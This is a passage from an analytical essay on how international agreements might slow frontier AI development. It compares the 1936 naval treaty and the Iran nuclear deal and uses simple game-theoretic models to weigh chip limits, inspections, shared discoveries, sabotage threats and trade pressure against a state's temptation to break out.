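The next agreement, the *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* of March 1936, bound only the United States, Britain and France at first, because Japan had left the talks. It limited battleships to 35,000 tons and their guns to a calibre of 14 inches. The gun limit would rise automatically to 16 inches if Japan or Italy did not accept it by April 1937, which it did. If a country outside the treaty built a ship that exceeded the limits, a member could exceed them too, after announcing by how much and why. The members would then try to agree on the smallest possible departure from the limits. After three months each was free to act, unless they had agreed otherwise.

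By early 1938 there were reports that Japan was building battleships above 35,000 tons, and Japan refused to confirm or deny them. The American secretary of state, Cordell Hull (1938), told his embassy in London that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of such a ship. He wanted to invoke the clause anyway, with no new upper limit on ships or guns. Within four days of Britain sending him a draft, he was ready to justify this on the grounds that Japan's silence left the members "no alternative" but to accept the reports.

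Officials in Washington disagreed about how far to go. According to a memorandum by Pierrepont Moffat of the State Department, the navy wanted to act alone and lift the limits on every type of ship. Norman Davis, who had led the American delegation in London, wanted to act with Britain and lift only the limits the United States meant to exceed. He also doubted that anyone could certify a Japanese breach.

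*Naval Expansion* (1938) reported that *The Times* hoped the three months' wait would be a "breathing space" in which the powers might still avoid a new competition. According to *Navy Strength* (1938), Japanese naval circles replied that Japan would have to build bigger ships if others did, and that a weaker navy needed secrecy.

The consultation did produce an upper limit of 45,000 tons, which Hull agreed to in May, largely because of British arguments. The 16-inch gun limit stayed in place. The new tonnage limit was higher than Britain wanted, but the First Lord of the Admiralty told Parliament it was the lowest the three countries could agree on (Hansard, 1938). He added that Britain would build nothing above 40,000 tons for now.

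The escalator clause thus turned an American demand for complete freedom into a shared, looser limit. It did not restrain Japan, which had begun building the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons with 18-inch guns, in November 1937. The three countries that agreed on the new limit were not preparing to fight each other, so the case is weak evidence that looser terms can restrain enemies. The naval treaties ended when war broke out in 1939.

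### Why an AI limit is harder to relax

Members of a cartel earn less when they ease its terms, but rivals who ease a limit on AI development move closer to the capability they agreed to postpone. Looser terms may therefore be most dangerous when rivals most need them to resist temptation.

The repeated game between two states shows both effects. With a discount factor of 0.8, a defector's future loss was 8. The agreement failed once the payoff from defecting reached 12, because the temptation was then 12 − 3 = 9. If the states allow each other some extra development for one period, each gets 2 instead of 3, because the weaker limit is worth less to both. A defector gets 9 instead of 12, because its rival has advanced too. The temptation falls to 9 − 2 = 7, so the agreement holds because the future loss of 8 is now larger.

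The extra development may also carry a chance *h* of a disaster that leaves both sides with nothing, whether or not one of them cheats. A defector loses the benefits of future cooperation only if no disaster occurs, so its expected loss falls to 8(1 − *h*). If *h* is above 12.5 percent, the loss is smaller than the temptation of 7, and easing the limit no longer saves the agreement. If cheating made a disaster more likely, each side would have more reason not to cheat, but both would still be running a risk that the original limit was meant to prevent.

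Two detailed proposals for AI agreements therefore keep their limits in place near the dangerous step. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. The agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. It aims to halt development before AI can automate AI research, for decades if necessary.

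The governments could change these thresholds later, but leaving them unchanged would also loosen the agreement, because better algorithms let developers get more from the same computation. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the proposed cap. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, developers could train an equally capable model within the cap after two years. Partly for this reason, Scher and colleagues would also restrict research on algorithms. Without those restrictions, a government that wanted to hold capability constant would have to keep lowering the cap, and each reduction would need a new agreement.

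*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project presents as a recommendation, takes a more gradual approach. The American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Until then, they let AI keep improving, mostly through greater computing power, but hold back progress in algorithms.

A schedule of rising limits gives each side more to gain from staying in the agreement than a permanent freeze would. But if both governments expect the limit on superintelligence to lift in 2040, each has less to lose by breaking it in 2039. One reader in the online discussion of the plan took its aim to be slowing AI just enough for safety research to get ahead, on the assumption that the treaty would eventually fall apart. A critic wanted the two governments instead to restrict the sharing of AI research and station officials in each other's laboratories. Another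 participant asked what would keep that arrangement stable once both governments knew of an algorithm so efficient that each could run a superintelligence in secret. Each would then have to hold back out of fear of the technology itself, which takes much stronger conviction than signing a treaty that also binds the other side.

### Easing something else

Rivals could keep the limit on the dangerous step and relax other terms. They might allow more commercial use of existing models, more defensive work, or shared access to a model that both governments supervise. Such a concession helps only if it makes restraint more attractive relative to a breakout.

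In the breakout example, continued restraint was worth *C* = 100, racing after a failed breakout *P* = 60, and winning *W* = 500. The table shows how different concessions would affect the highest chance of success at which a state still complies. The sizes of the changes are invented.

| Concession | *C* | *P* | *W* | Highest chance of success at which restraint holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 60 | 500 | 9.1% |
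| Commercial benefits that a defector keeps | 120 | 80 | 520 | 9.1% |
| Commercial benefits that a defector loses if its breakout fails | 120 | 60 | 500 | 13.6% |
| Defensive work that makes winning less valuable | 100 | 60 | 300 | 16.7% |
| The last two together | 120 | 60 | 300 | 25.0% |

Extra commercial freedom encourages a state to comply only if the state would lose it by breaking the agreement. Access to the other side's market or chips could be made conditional in this way. Scher and colleagues propose a similar incentive for other countries, which would get access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses if they joined. The concession also has to be large, since commercial benefits worth 5 instead of 20 would raise the limit only from 9.1 to 10.2 percent.

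More commercial use could also make a breakout easier, because a data centre built for customers can run a secret training project. In the discussion of Plan A, one participant preferred to restrict the supply of chips and let algorithms improve, rather than build many new data centres. He thought this might gain 15 to 30 years.

Defensive work has a larger effect in the table because it reduces the value of the breakthrough. If both countries use existing models to find and repair flaws in their power grids and banks, a new cyberweapon will achieve less against either. But the same models can also find flaws to attack. Some defences also frighten rivals, as missile defence did. Repairing civilian software is less likely to do so than shielding one side's nuclear forces.

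If both sides had access to a shared, supervised model, a defector would have to build something considerably better to gain an advantage. The side in the lead would give up the most by sharing, because its rival would gain new abilities. A shared model that was good at AI research would also bring both sides closer to the breakthrough, so they would have to prevent its use in that research, which is difficult with a general-purpose system.

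Governments can also link one concession to another. Bagwell and Staiger point out that countries which trade in several markets can link them, so that a country that cheats in one market risks its gains in another where it has little reason to cheat. A government that valued access to foreign chips might abide by a strict limit on automated research to keep that access, even if it would have broken the limit had the two not been linked.

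### When one side asks for relief

A government that wants to race has a reason to exaggerate the pressure it is under. In 1938 the United States invoked the escalator clause based on reports and a rival's silence. Its suspicion was correct, but the same reasoning would have led it to invoke the clause even if the reports had been false. Silence would be even weaker evidence in AI, where companies routinely hide their methods.

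Requiring governments to give something up in exchange for relief would discourage false claims, but the request itself could still reveal dangerous information. In Rotemberg and Saloner's model all firms can see the boom, and in the managed-trade model both countries can see the surge. Bagwell and Staiger (2004), in *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure and the GATT/WTO Escape Clause*, instead model governments that know only their own political pressure. A trade minister's request for relief might reveal that domestic steelmakers are lobbying hard, which threatens nobody, but a government that asks to exceed an AI limit reveals that it may be close to a breakthrough. Its rival might respond by racing, so a government under real pressure could find it safer to cheat than to ask.

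The two sides could avoid such requests by tying looser terms to something both can observe, such as the results of tests they run together. The terms would then loosen for both at once, and neither would have to admit anything. But the tests would have to measure the temptation reasonably well, and they could miss a secret model altogether.

A waiting period such as the naval treaty's three months has a similar weakness. It gives the other side time to respond, which is useful if the side asking for relief would need years to benefit. But leads in AI now last only months, and a government that believed success was weeks away would have little reason to give three months' notice.

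### When there is no calm afterwards

Looser terms also have to be rare. In the repeated game, easing the limit reduced each state's payoff from 2 above the racing payoff to 1 above it. If the states eased it permanently, a defector's future loss would be 4 × 1 = 4, well below the temptation of 7. If each future period instead calls for looser terms with probability *f*, the future loss is 4(2 − *f*). This is at least 7, and so enough to deter defection, only if *f* is 25 percent or less.

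Trade negotiators can satisfy this condition more easily, because a country can lower a tariff again when a surge ends. AI researchers cannot unlearn a method they discovered while a limit was relaxed, so each concession may become the starting point for the next, much as the treaty limit on battleship guns rose from 14 to 16 inches and never came back down.

An escape clause for one side depends even more on a calm future. In Rosendorff and Milner's account, a country tolerates its partner's temporary escape because it may want to use the clause itself one day. A rival would not expect to get that chance if it thought the escape would give the other side a decisive strategic advantage. The penalty for using the clause would also stop working. In the earlier example, a penalty of 6 worked because the agreement was worth 8. If an approaching breakthrough cut that value to 5, the government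 would leave the agreement rather than accept the penalty, and a penalty low enough to keep it in would deter few false claims.

Easing the terms for both sides at once leaves neither owing the other repayment, but each must still expect the agreement to be worth keeping in the next period. That is plausible if the relaxed limit allows a better commercial model or a few months' advantage in cyber operations, but much less plausible if the next step would settle which side dominates.

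## Which other treaty terms could stop a last-minute race?

Besides loosening their limits, rivals can reduce what a cheater expects to gain. In the breakout example, continued restraint is worth *C* = 100, racing after a failed breakout is worth *P* = 60, and winning is worth *W* = 500, so a state complies if its chance of success, *q*, is at most 9.1 percent. Some treaty terms would lower *q* by making a breakout slower or easier to detect. Others would make winning less valuable compared with restraint, or increase what a state loses by trying.

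### How the Iran deal bought time

In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France and Germany to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The American negotiators wanted Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, to be at least a year. They did not count the further months Iran would need to build the weapon.

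The calculation divides the remaining enrichment work by the work the centrifuges can do in a year. The figures below are rough. A unit is a separative work unit, the standard measure of enrichment, and each of Iran's older centrifuges did a little less than one unit a year.

| | Before the deal | Under the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Working centrifuges | about 10,000 | 5,060 |
| Enrichment work per year | about 9,000 units | about 4,500 units |
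| Stock of low-enriched uranium | several tonnes | 300 kg |
| Work remaining for one bomb | about 1,300 units | about 4,500 units |
| Breakout time | about 2 months | about 1 year |

Most of the work of enriching uranium comes at the start, so Iran had already done much of the enrichment needed for a bomb by building its stockpile. Removing most of the stockpile but no centrifuges would have raised the breakout time to six months, while removing half the centrifuges but leaving the stockpile would have raised it only to about three and a half.

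Inspectors monitored the declared sites continuously, and Iran could delay their entry to a suspicious site elsewhere by about 24 days at most. The other governments would therefore have had most of a year to respond to a breakout.

The deal instead failed because the United States left it in May 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly found Iran within the main limits. Iran began to exceed those limits a year later, and in 2023 a senior American defence official put the breakout time at about 12 days. A long breakout time protects an agreement from a sudden dash by the restricted side, but it doesn't stop the other side from leaving.

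### Why AI breakout times shrink

AI breakout time has the same form: the number of computing operations still needed to train a dangerous model, divided by the number a state's chips can perform in a day. If the model needs 10²⁷ operations and the state has 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each performing about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, training would take about 290 days.

A bomb always takes the same amount of enrichment work, but Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing operations needed for a given AI ability fall by a factor of three each year. After two years at that rate, the same chips would need only 32 days. A single discovery can also reduce the operations needed. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut them by a factor of about seven.

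Existing models resemble Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium, because a state that owns a model just below the agreed limit has already done much of the work needed to exceed it. A treaty that capped chips but let both sides keep improving their models could therefore leave the breakout time short.

Scher and colleagues considered the objection that their draft treaty leaves too many chips. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a state might need a decade or more to rebuild them, giving others much longer to intervene. The draft keeps the chips so people can go on using current AI, and relies on monitoring and enforcement instead.

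The AI Futures Project's Plan A would restrict research on algorithms but add chips. In the post *Plan A*, Larsen (2026), one of the scenario's authors, reports Tom Davidson's criticism that the added chips would be "dry tinder", because companies could quickly turn all that computing power to the restricted research if the deal collapsed. Larsen accepts that limiting chips instead of algorithms might be easier to enforce.

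But removing chips makes any hidden ones more valuable. A secret project with 100,000 chips would be far behind if companies were legally using 200 million, but might lead the world if they had none. The project would still have to turn its AI into weapons or factories, which other countries would be more likely to notice than the chips.

### Finding the chips

To shorten the monitoring lag, inspectors have to check what happens in known data centres, and intelligence agencies have to find any undeclared ones. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, governments would trace chips through sales records, mandatory reports, electricity use, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would take about 18 days to reach the level of training that governments would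 monitor, and about five years to reach the level they would ban.

Plan A would have the United States and China take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to data centres that the other side can audit. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who worked on the scenario, reports an estimate that the two countries could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. The estimate relies on customer records from the very few companies that design or make advanced chips, which would show where most of the chips went. Electricity use could also help locate the largest data centres, since they use as much as a power plant produces.

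Smuggling is a reason for doubt. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's computing power. On those figures, 1.5 percent of China's total would be about 30,000 H100-equivalents, and the gap between the low and high estimates for smuggled chips alone is more than 40 times that.

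Smugglers hid these chips from the United States, and Beijing may know much better where they are. If China cooperated, it could probably help inspectors find most of them. But then the 98.5 percent would depend partly on the honesty of the government they were inspecting.

### Could a hidden project win?

To win, a covert project would have to both stay hidden and advance fast enough. Plan A puts the chance of this at less than 10 percent in its scenario and concludes that the project would not be worth attempting, according to a passage that a reader quotes on the AI Futures Project's blog. Plan A's reasoning about speed, according to Astral Codex Ten, is that a country with only 1.5 percent of its chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself.

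That figure depends on how much a shortage of chips slows research. Larsen's best guess is that with a tenth of the computing power, an intelligence explosion would take six times as long. If the same relationship held for larger cuts, a process that took one year with all of a country's chips would take about 26 years with 1.5 percent of them. If it took three months with all the chips, the hidden project would need six to seven years. The team's 80 percent range for the slowdown from a tenfold cut is 3.5 to 8 times, and the lower figure would reduce the 26 years to about 10. Larsen says team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

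Even a chance slightly below 10 percent might be too high to deter a state. In the breakout example the limit is 9.1 percent, and that assumes the other side punishes every failed attempt. A covert project can also fail without anybody noticing, in which case the state keeps all the benefits of restraint. Let *d* be the chance that the other side discovers the project before it succeeds. Leaving aside what the project costs, cheating does not pay if

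*q*(*W* − *C*) ≤ *d*(*C* − *P*).

With the example's values, this becomes 400*q* ≤ 40*d*, so discovery must be at least ten times as likely as success. If the project has a 5 percent chance of winning, the other side needs at least a 50 percent chance of discovering it, and if the project's chance is 9 percent, the other side needs at least 90 percent.

The reader who quoted the estimate objected that China could gain even if its secret project never won, because signing the agreement would slow the United States and the project would cost China little. This objection is weaker if China slows down too, because it then gives up some of its own progress in exchange for the American slowdown. The objection applies more strongly to a side that expects to lose an open race.

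### Looking inside

A list of chips does not show what the chips compute. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes attaching a device to every wire that carries information into or out of a data centre. The device would record a hash of the data, a short code that the owner could not reproduce from different data. An auditor could later ask for the original data, confirm that it matches the code, and have a secure facility check it without revealing commercial secrets.

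The method aims to prevent a company from running a secret job in a declared data centre and sending the results out over the network. It cannot find undeclared data centres. It also detects violations only after they happen, and the delay depends on how often auditors ask questions.

Auditors could also check how a company divides its computing power. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes an example company that uses 66 percent of its computing power to make AI more capable and would use 20 percent under a slowdown. Each company would log every job, with its purpose and the chip time it used. Dean and Larsen consider the basic version too easy to cheat, but argue that extra safeguards could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all the company's computing power, the uncertainty inside declared data centres would be larger than the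 1.5 percent that would be missed outside them, according to Plan A.

Neither method would reveal a new algorithm on a researcher's whiteboard. Scher and colleagues therefore propose that governments interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. They think this is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the most dangerous work. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar one would be evidence of forbidden research.

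Evaluators who worked inside a laboratory every day, as Dario Amodei has proposed, could learn of such a discovery sooner. But foreign evaluators might pass the discovery to their own government, and domestic ones would answer to a government that may be planning the breakout. Mixed teams would make it harder for one government to hide a discovery, but the other would almost certainly learn about it. Evaluators could also watch only the laboratories that their hosts disclose.

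### When the leader shares its discoveries

A treaty can give rivals less reason to cheat, instead of trying to catch them. Stafford and Trager propose the "IAEA Solution", named after the International Atomic Energy Agency. Under it, the leader in a technology race regularly shares some of its discoveries, and in return the laggard gives up research on the most dangerous technology.

In one model, two states gain knowledge through research that costs money and sometimes causes accidents that hurt both. Any discovery might be transformative AI, a breakthrough that benefits whoever makes it and harms the other. The states can make a deal in which only the leader does research. Each time it discovers something, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard starts research, both race from then on.

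The laggard saves the cost of research and receives methods that the leader has already tested. The leader has no competitor and faces fewer accidents. Because the gap between them never widens, the laggard can still credibly threaten to resume racing. If the leader paid cash instead, the gap would widen and the threat would lose its credibility.

Whether both sides keep the bargain depends on the gap. Stafford and Trager give this example, with the gap counted in discoveries:

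| Leader's head start | Would the laggard comply? | Would the leader share? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No, it might still win | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 or more | Yes | No, the laggard is little threat |

Cooperation therefore works only at a gap of two. Stafford and Trager call this the "Goldilocks effect". If losing the race were much less harmful than in this example, cooperation would not work at any gap, because the leader would no longer give anything away to avoid a race. If everyday advances in AI were less profitable, a laggard that was far enough behind would always stay out of the race.

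Their historical case is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should stop the spread of nuclear weapons, but countries without the weapons objected to a permanent division between nuclear and non-nuclear states. Some of these countries could have built a bomb within about a decade. The superpowers revised the draft to promise non-nuclear states help with civilian nuclear energy, subject to inspection. About 40 countries have had the ability to build nuclear weapons, and nine have done so.

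The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not show that sharing would stop a last-minute race. Its five recognised nuclear powers already had the weapon and kept it. Some studies cited by Stafford and Trager found that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek a bomb, although one also found that treaty members were less likely to start a weapons programme. North Korea joined the treaty in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

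For AI, a more serious weakness is that the conditions that sustain the bargain stop holding as the breakthrough approaches. Stafford and Trager find that the bargain can survive even if the leader cannot check whether the laggard is doing secret research, provided that accidents are likely or the breakthrough is probably many periods away. The Goldilocks effect also requires that any single discovery is unlikely to be the breakthrough. The bargain could help two rivals reach the point where a breakthrough is near on better terms, but the laggard would then have to let the leader win.

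### When both sides get the breakthrough

Plan A tries to prevent a last-minute race by keeping anyone from winning it. The AI Futures Project recommends making all AI research public and letting dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. According to Astral Codex Ten, the United States and China would together raise a shared limit on AI capabilities, and everyone could use the resulting models.

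As with any shared model, a defector would then gain less by winning. Cutting *W* from 500 to 250 in the breakout example raises the limit from 9.1 to 21 percent. However, public research would also help a covert project by letting it start from the world's best methods. If this raised its chance of success from 5 to 25 percent, sharing would make a breakout more attractive. Plan A would reduce this danger by slowing algorithm research.

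Equal access to a model does not guarantee equal gains from it. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of America's economy growing 150 percent a year while China's grows 100 percent. If the two started at the same size, America's would be about nine times as large as China's after ten years. Plan A would therefore confine the fastest AI-driven growth to special zones that all the countries monitor, which makes it a much larger agreement than a limit on training.

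### Deterrence by sabotage

A state that expects a successful rival to dominate it can try to stop the rival's breakout. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues describe a form of deterrence based on this threat, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. No state makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance, because each expects the others to sabotage its project. Sabotage could begin with covert cyberattacks and escalate to missile strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think this threat already exists, because large AI projects are fairly easy to damage.

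Sabotage directly lowers *q*. To bring a breakout's chance of success down to the 9.1 percent limit, rivals need to stop about 55 percent of attempts if the chance would otherwise be 20 percent, and about 82 percent if it would otherwise be 50 percent. They have to detect the project, decide what to do and carry out the attack before the breakout time runs out. A rival that learns of the project a month before it succeeds may have time to do this, but one that learns a day before probably does not.

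A state that attacks too readily is also dangerous. Suppose a government suspects a rival of attempting a breakout that would have an 80 percent chance of success if left alone. Attacking has a payoff of 40 whether or not the suspicion is right, because of the damage and the risk of war. If losing counts as 0, the government should attack only when it is at least 68 percent sure. If losing counts as −500, as bad as winning is good, that threshold falls to 12 percent. Nearly nine in ten attacks at that level of suspicion would hit a complying rival.

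Governments can reduce this danger by getting better information. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest making the stages of escalation clear in advance and placing data centres away from cities. Plan A includes a similar threat, called "mutually assured compute destruction", but combines it with inspections and public research. Each side would then know where to strike and have better evidence for deciding whether to do so.

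Attacks on nuclear programmes show that even successful sabotage may only delay a determined state. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq pursued a larger secret programme. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed and damaged Iranian nuclear sites. Iran then suspended cooperation with international inspectors, which left the attackers with less information about what remained.

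### Throttling trade

Economic pressure is less dangerous than missiles. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that China will not sign a pacing agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. They therefore argue that the United States should seek a deal that binds both sides, and be ready to threaten to restrict trade to get China to accept it.

A similar threat could help enforce a deal once both sides had signed it. If a state also lost 20 in trade after a failed breakout, *P* would fall from 60 to 40 and the limit would rise from 9.1 to 13 percent. China supplies most of the world's processed rare earths, which American industry needs, so it could make the same threat against the United States.

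The threat is hard to believe because carrying it out would also hurt the side that made it. Washington and Beijing rapidly escalated their restrictions on trade and technology in 2025, then negotiated to remove them. By the end of that year, the Trump administration was holding back new sanctions and export controls over Chinese cyberespionage for fear of upsetting the truce, according to Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026). A breakout would be far more serious than espionage, but the first evidence of one might be no clearer than the evidence of espionage.

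Trade measures also take months or years to do their full damage. A government that expected to win the race within weeks could ignore them, and might expect to dictate new terms of trade afterwards. Throttling trade is therefore more useful for pushing a reluctant government to negotiate than for stopping a breakout that has already begun.

### Should rivals sign early or late?

Two rivals can most easily agree on equal limits when neither knows who would win a race. Suppose restraint is worth 100 to each, while a race would bring the winner 180 and the loser −60. If each has an even chance of winning, each expects only 60 from a race, so both should sign. Once one side thinks its chance of winning is above two thirds, it does better by refusing. At 80 percent, it expects 132 from a race and its rival expects −12.

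The leader can become willing to sign again if the danger of racing becomes obvious. If both sides come to believe that racing has a 30 percent chance of ruining them both, and they value ruin at 0, the race is worth only 92 to the leader, so it should sign. On these numbers, the worst time to negotiate is when one side is confident of winning but not yet afraid of what it is building.

The United States and China may already be in that middle period. American models are ahead, and Plan A says China might accept a deal partly because an enforced tie would suit the side that is behind. The same tie would give Washington a reason to refuse. But with leads of only a few months, neither government can be sure which country would make the breakthrough, so both may still find an equal limit acceptable.

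Waiting for clearer danger has political advantages. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that neither government was worried enough to halt AI development. Public opinion may have moved further than official policy. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October 2026 poll in which 64 percent of American adults thought AI was developing too fast.

However, Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. If the governments wait until one exists, they would have to control how people use it as well as how companies train its successors. They would also have to find more chips, and perhaps secret state facilities that don't exist today. In Plan A, the two countries reach their deal in 2029, only a year before superintelligence would otherwise have arrived. Astral Codex Ten adds that the monitoring technology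 would take one to two years to prepare, so even governments that wanted to sign late would have to start work on it well beforehand.

An agreement signed early may lapse or weaken before it is needed. Astral Codex Ten cites New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, which Russia suspended in 2023 and which expired in 2026. Better chips and algorithms would also make an AI limit easier to evade each year, until a dangerous model could be trained on equipment that a university might own.

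*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests the United States could start with limits at home and extend them to other countries later. American restraint would slow China too, since Chinese companies would have less capable models to copy and fewer new methods to steal. It would also give American regulators practice. But China would benefit from the American slowdown before promising anything, which might weaken its interest in a deal.

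Rivals could bring a treaty's terms into force in stages. They could begin early with chip registers, test inspections and agreed procedures for suspected violations, which would slow development very little. The strict limits could follow once both governments had seen the monitoring work. Scher and colleagues propose a staged approach of this kind. It would give inspectors time to learn what normal activity looks like, so they would be less likely to mistake it for a breakout when the stakes were highest.

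A breakthrough would test these terms most if it arrived within days or weeks, needed only a few chips, or was known only to the side closest to it. The table gives a judgement of how well each term would hold up.

| Term | Sudden breakthrough | Little computing power needed | Known to one side only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer chips | Partly, if the last step still needs a large training run | No | Yes, because the shortage limits both sides regardless |
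| Chip tracking and inspected data centres | Only if inspectors report within days | No | Partly, since a large run is visible but an idea is not |
| Evaluators inside laboratories | Partly, if they can raise the alarm at once | Partly, in declared laboratories | Yes, if they understand the discovery and may report it |
| Leader shares older discoveries | No, because the bargain needs a distant breakthrough | No, because the laggard can do secret research cheaply | No, because the leader can keep the decisive discovery |
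| Both sides share results | Partly, if sharing is immediate | Partly, but others could copy the results too | No, unless evaluators can detect what a side withholds |
| Sabotage | No, unless rivals can attack within days | No, because there is no large target | No, because the rival does not know it should attack |
| Trade throttling | No, because the damage comes too slowly | Partly, if evidence of cheating emerges early | No |
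| Early signature | Yes, if monitoring is already in force | Only if the agreement also covers research | Partly, because both sides accept inspection beforehand |
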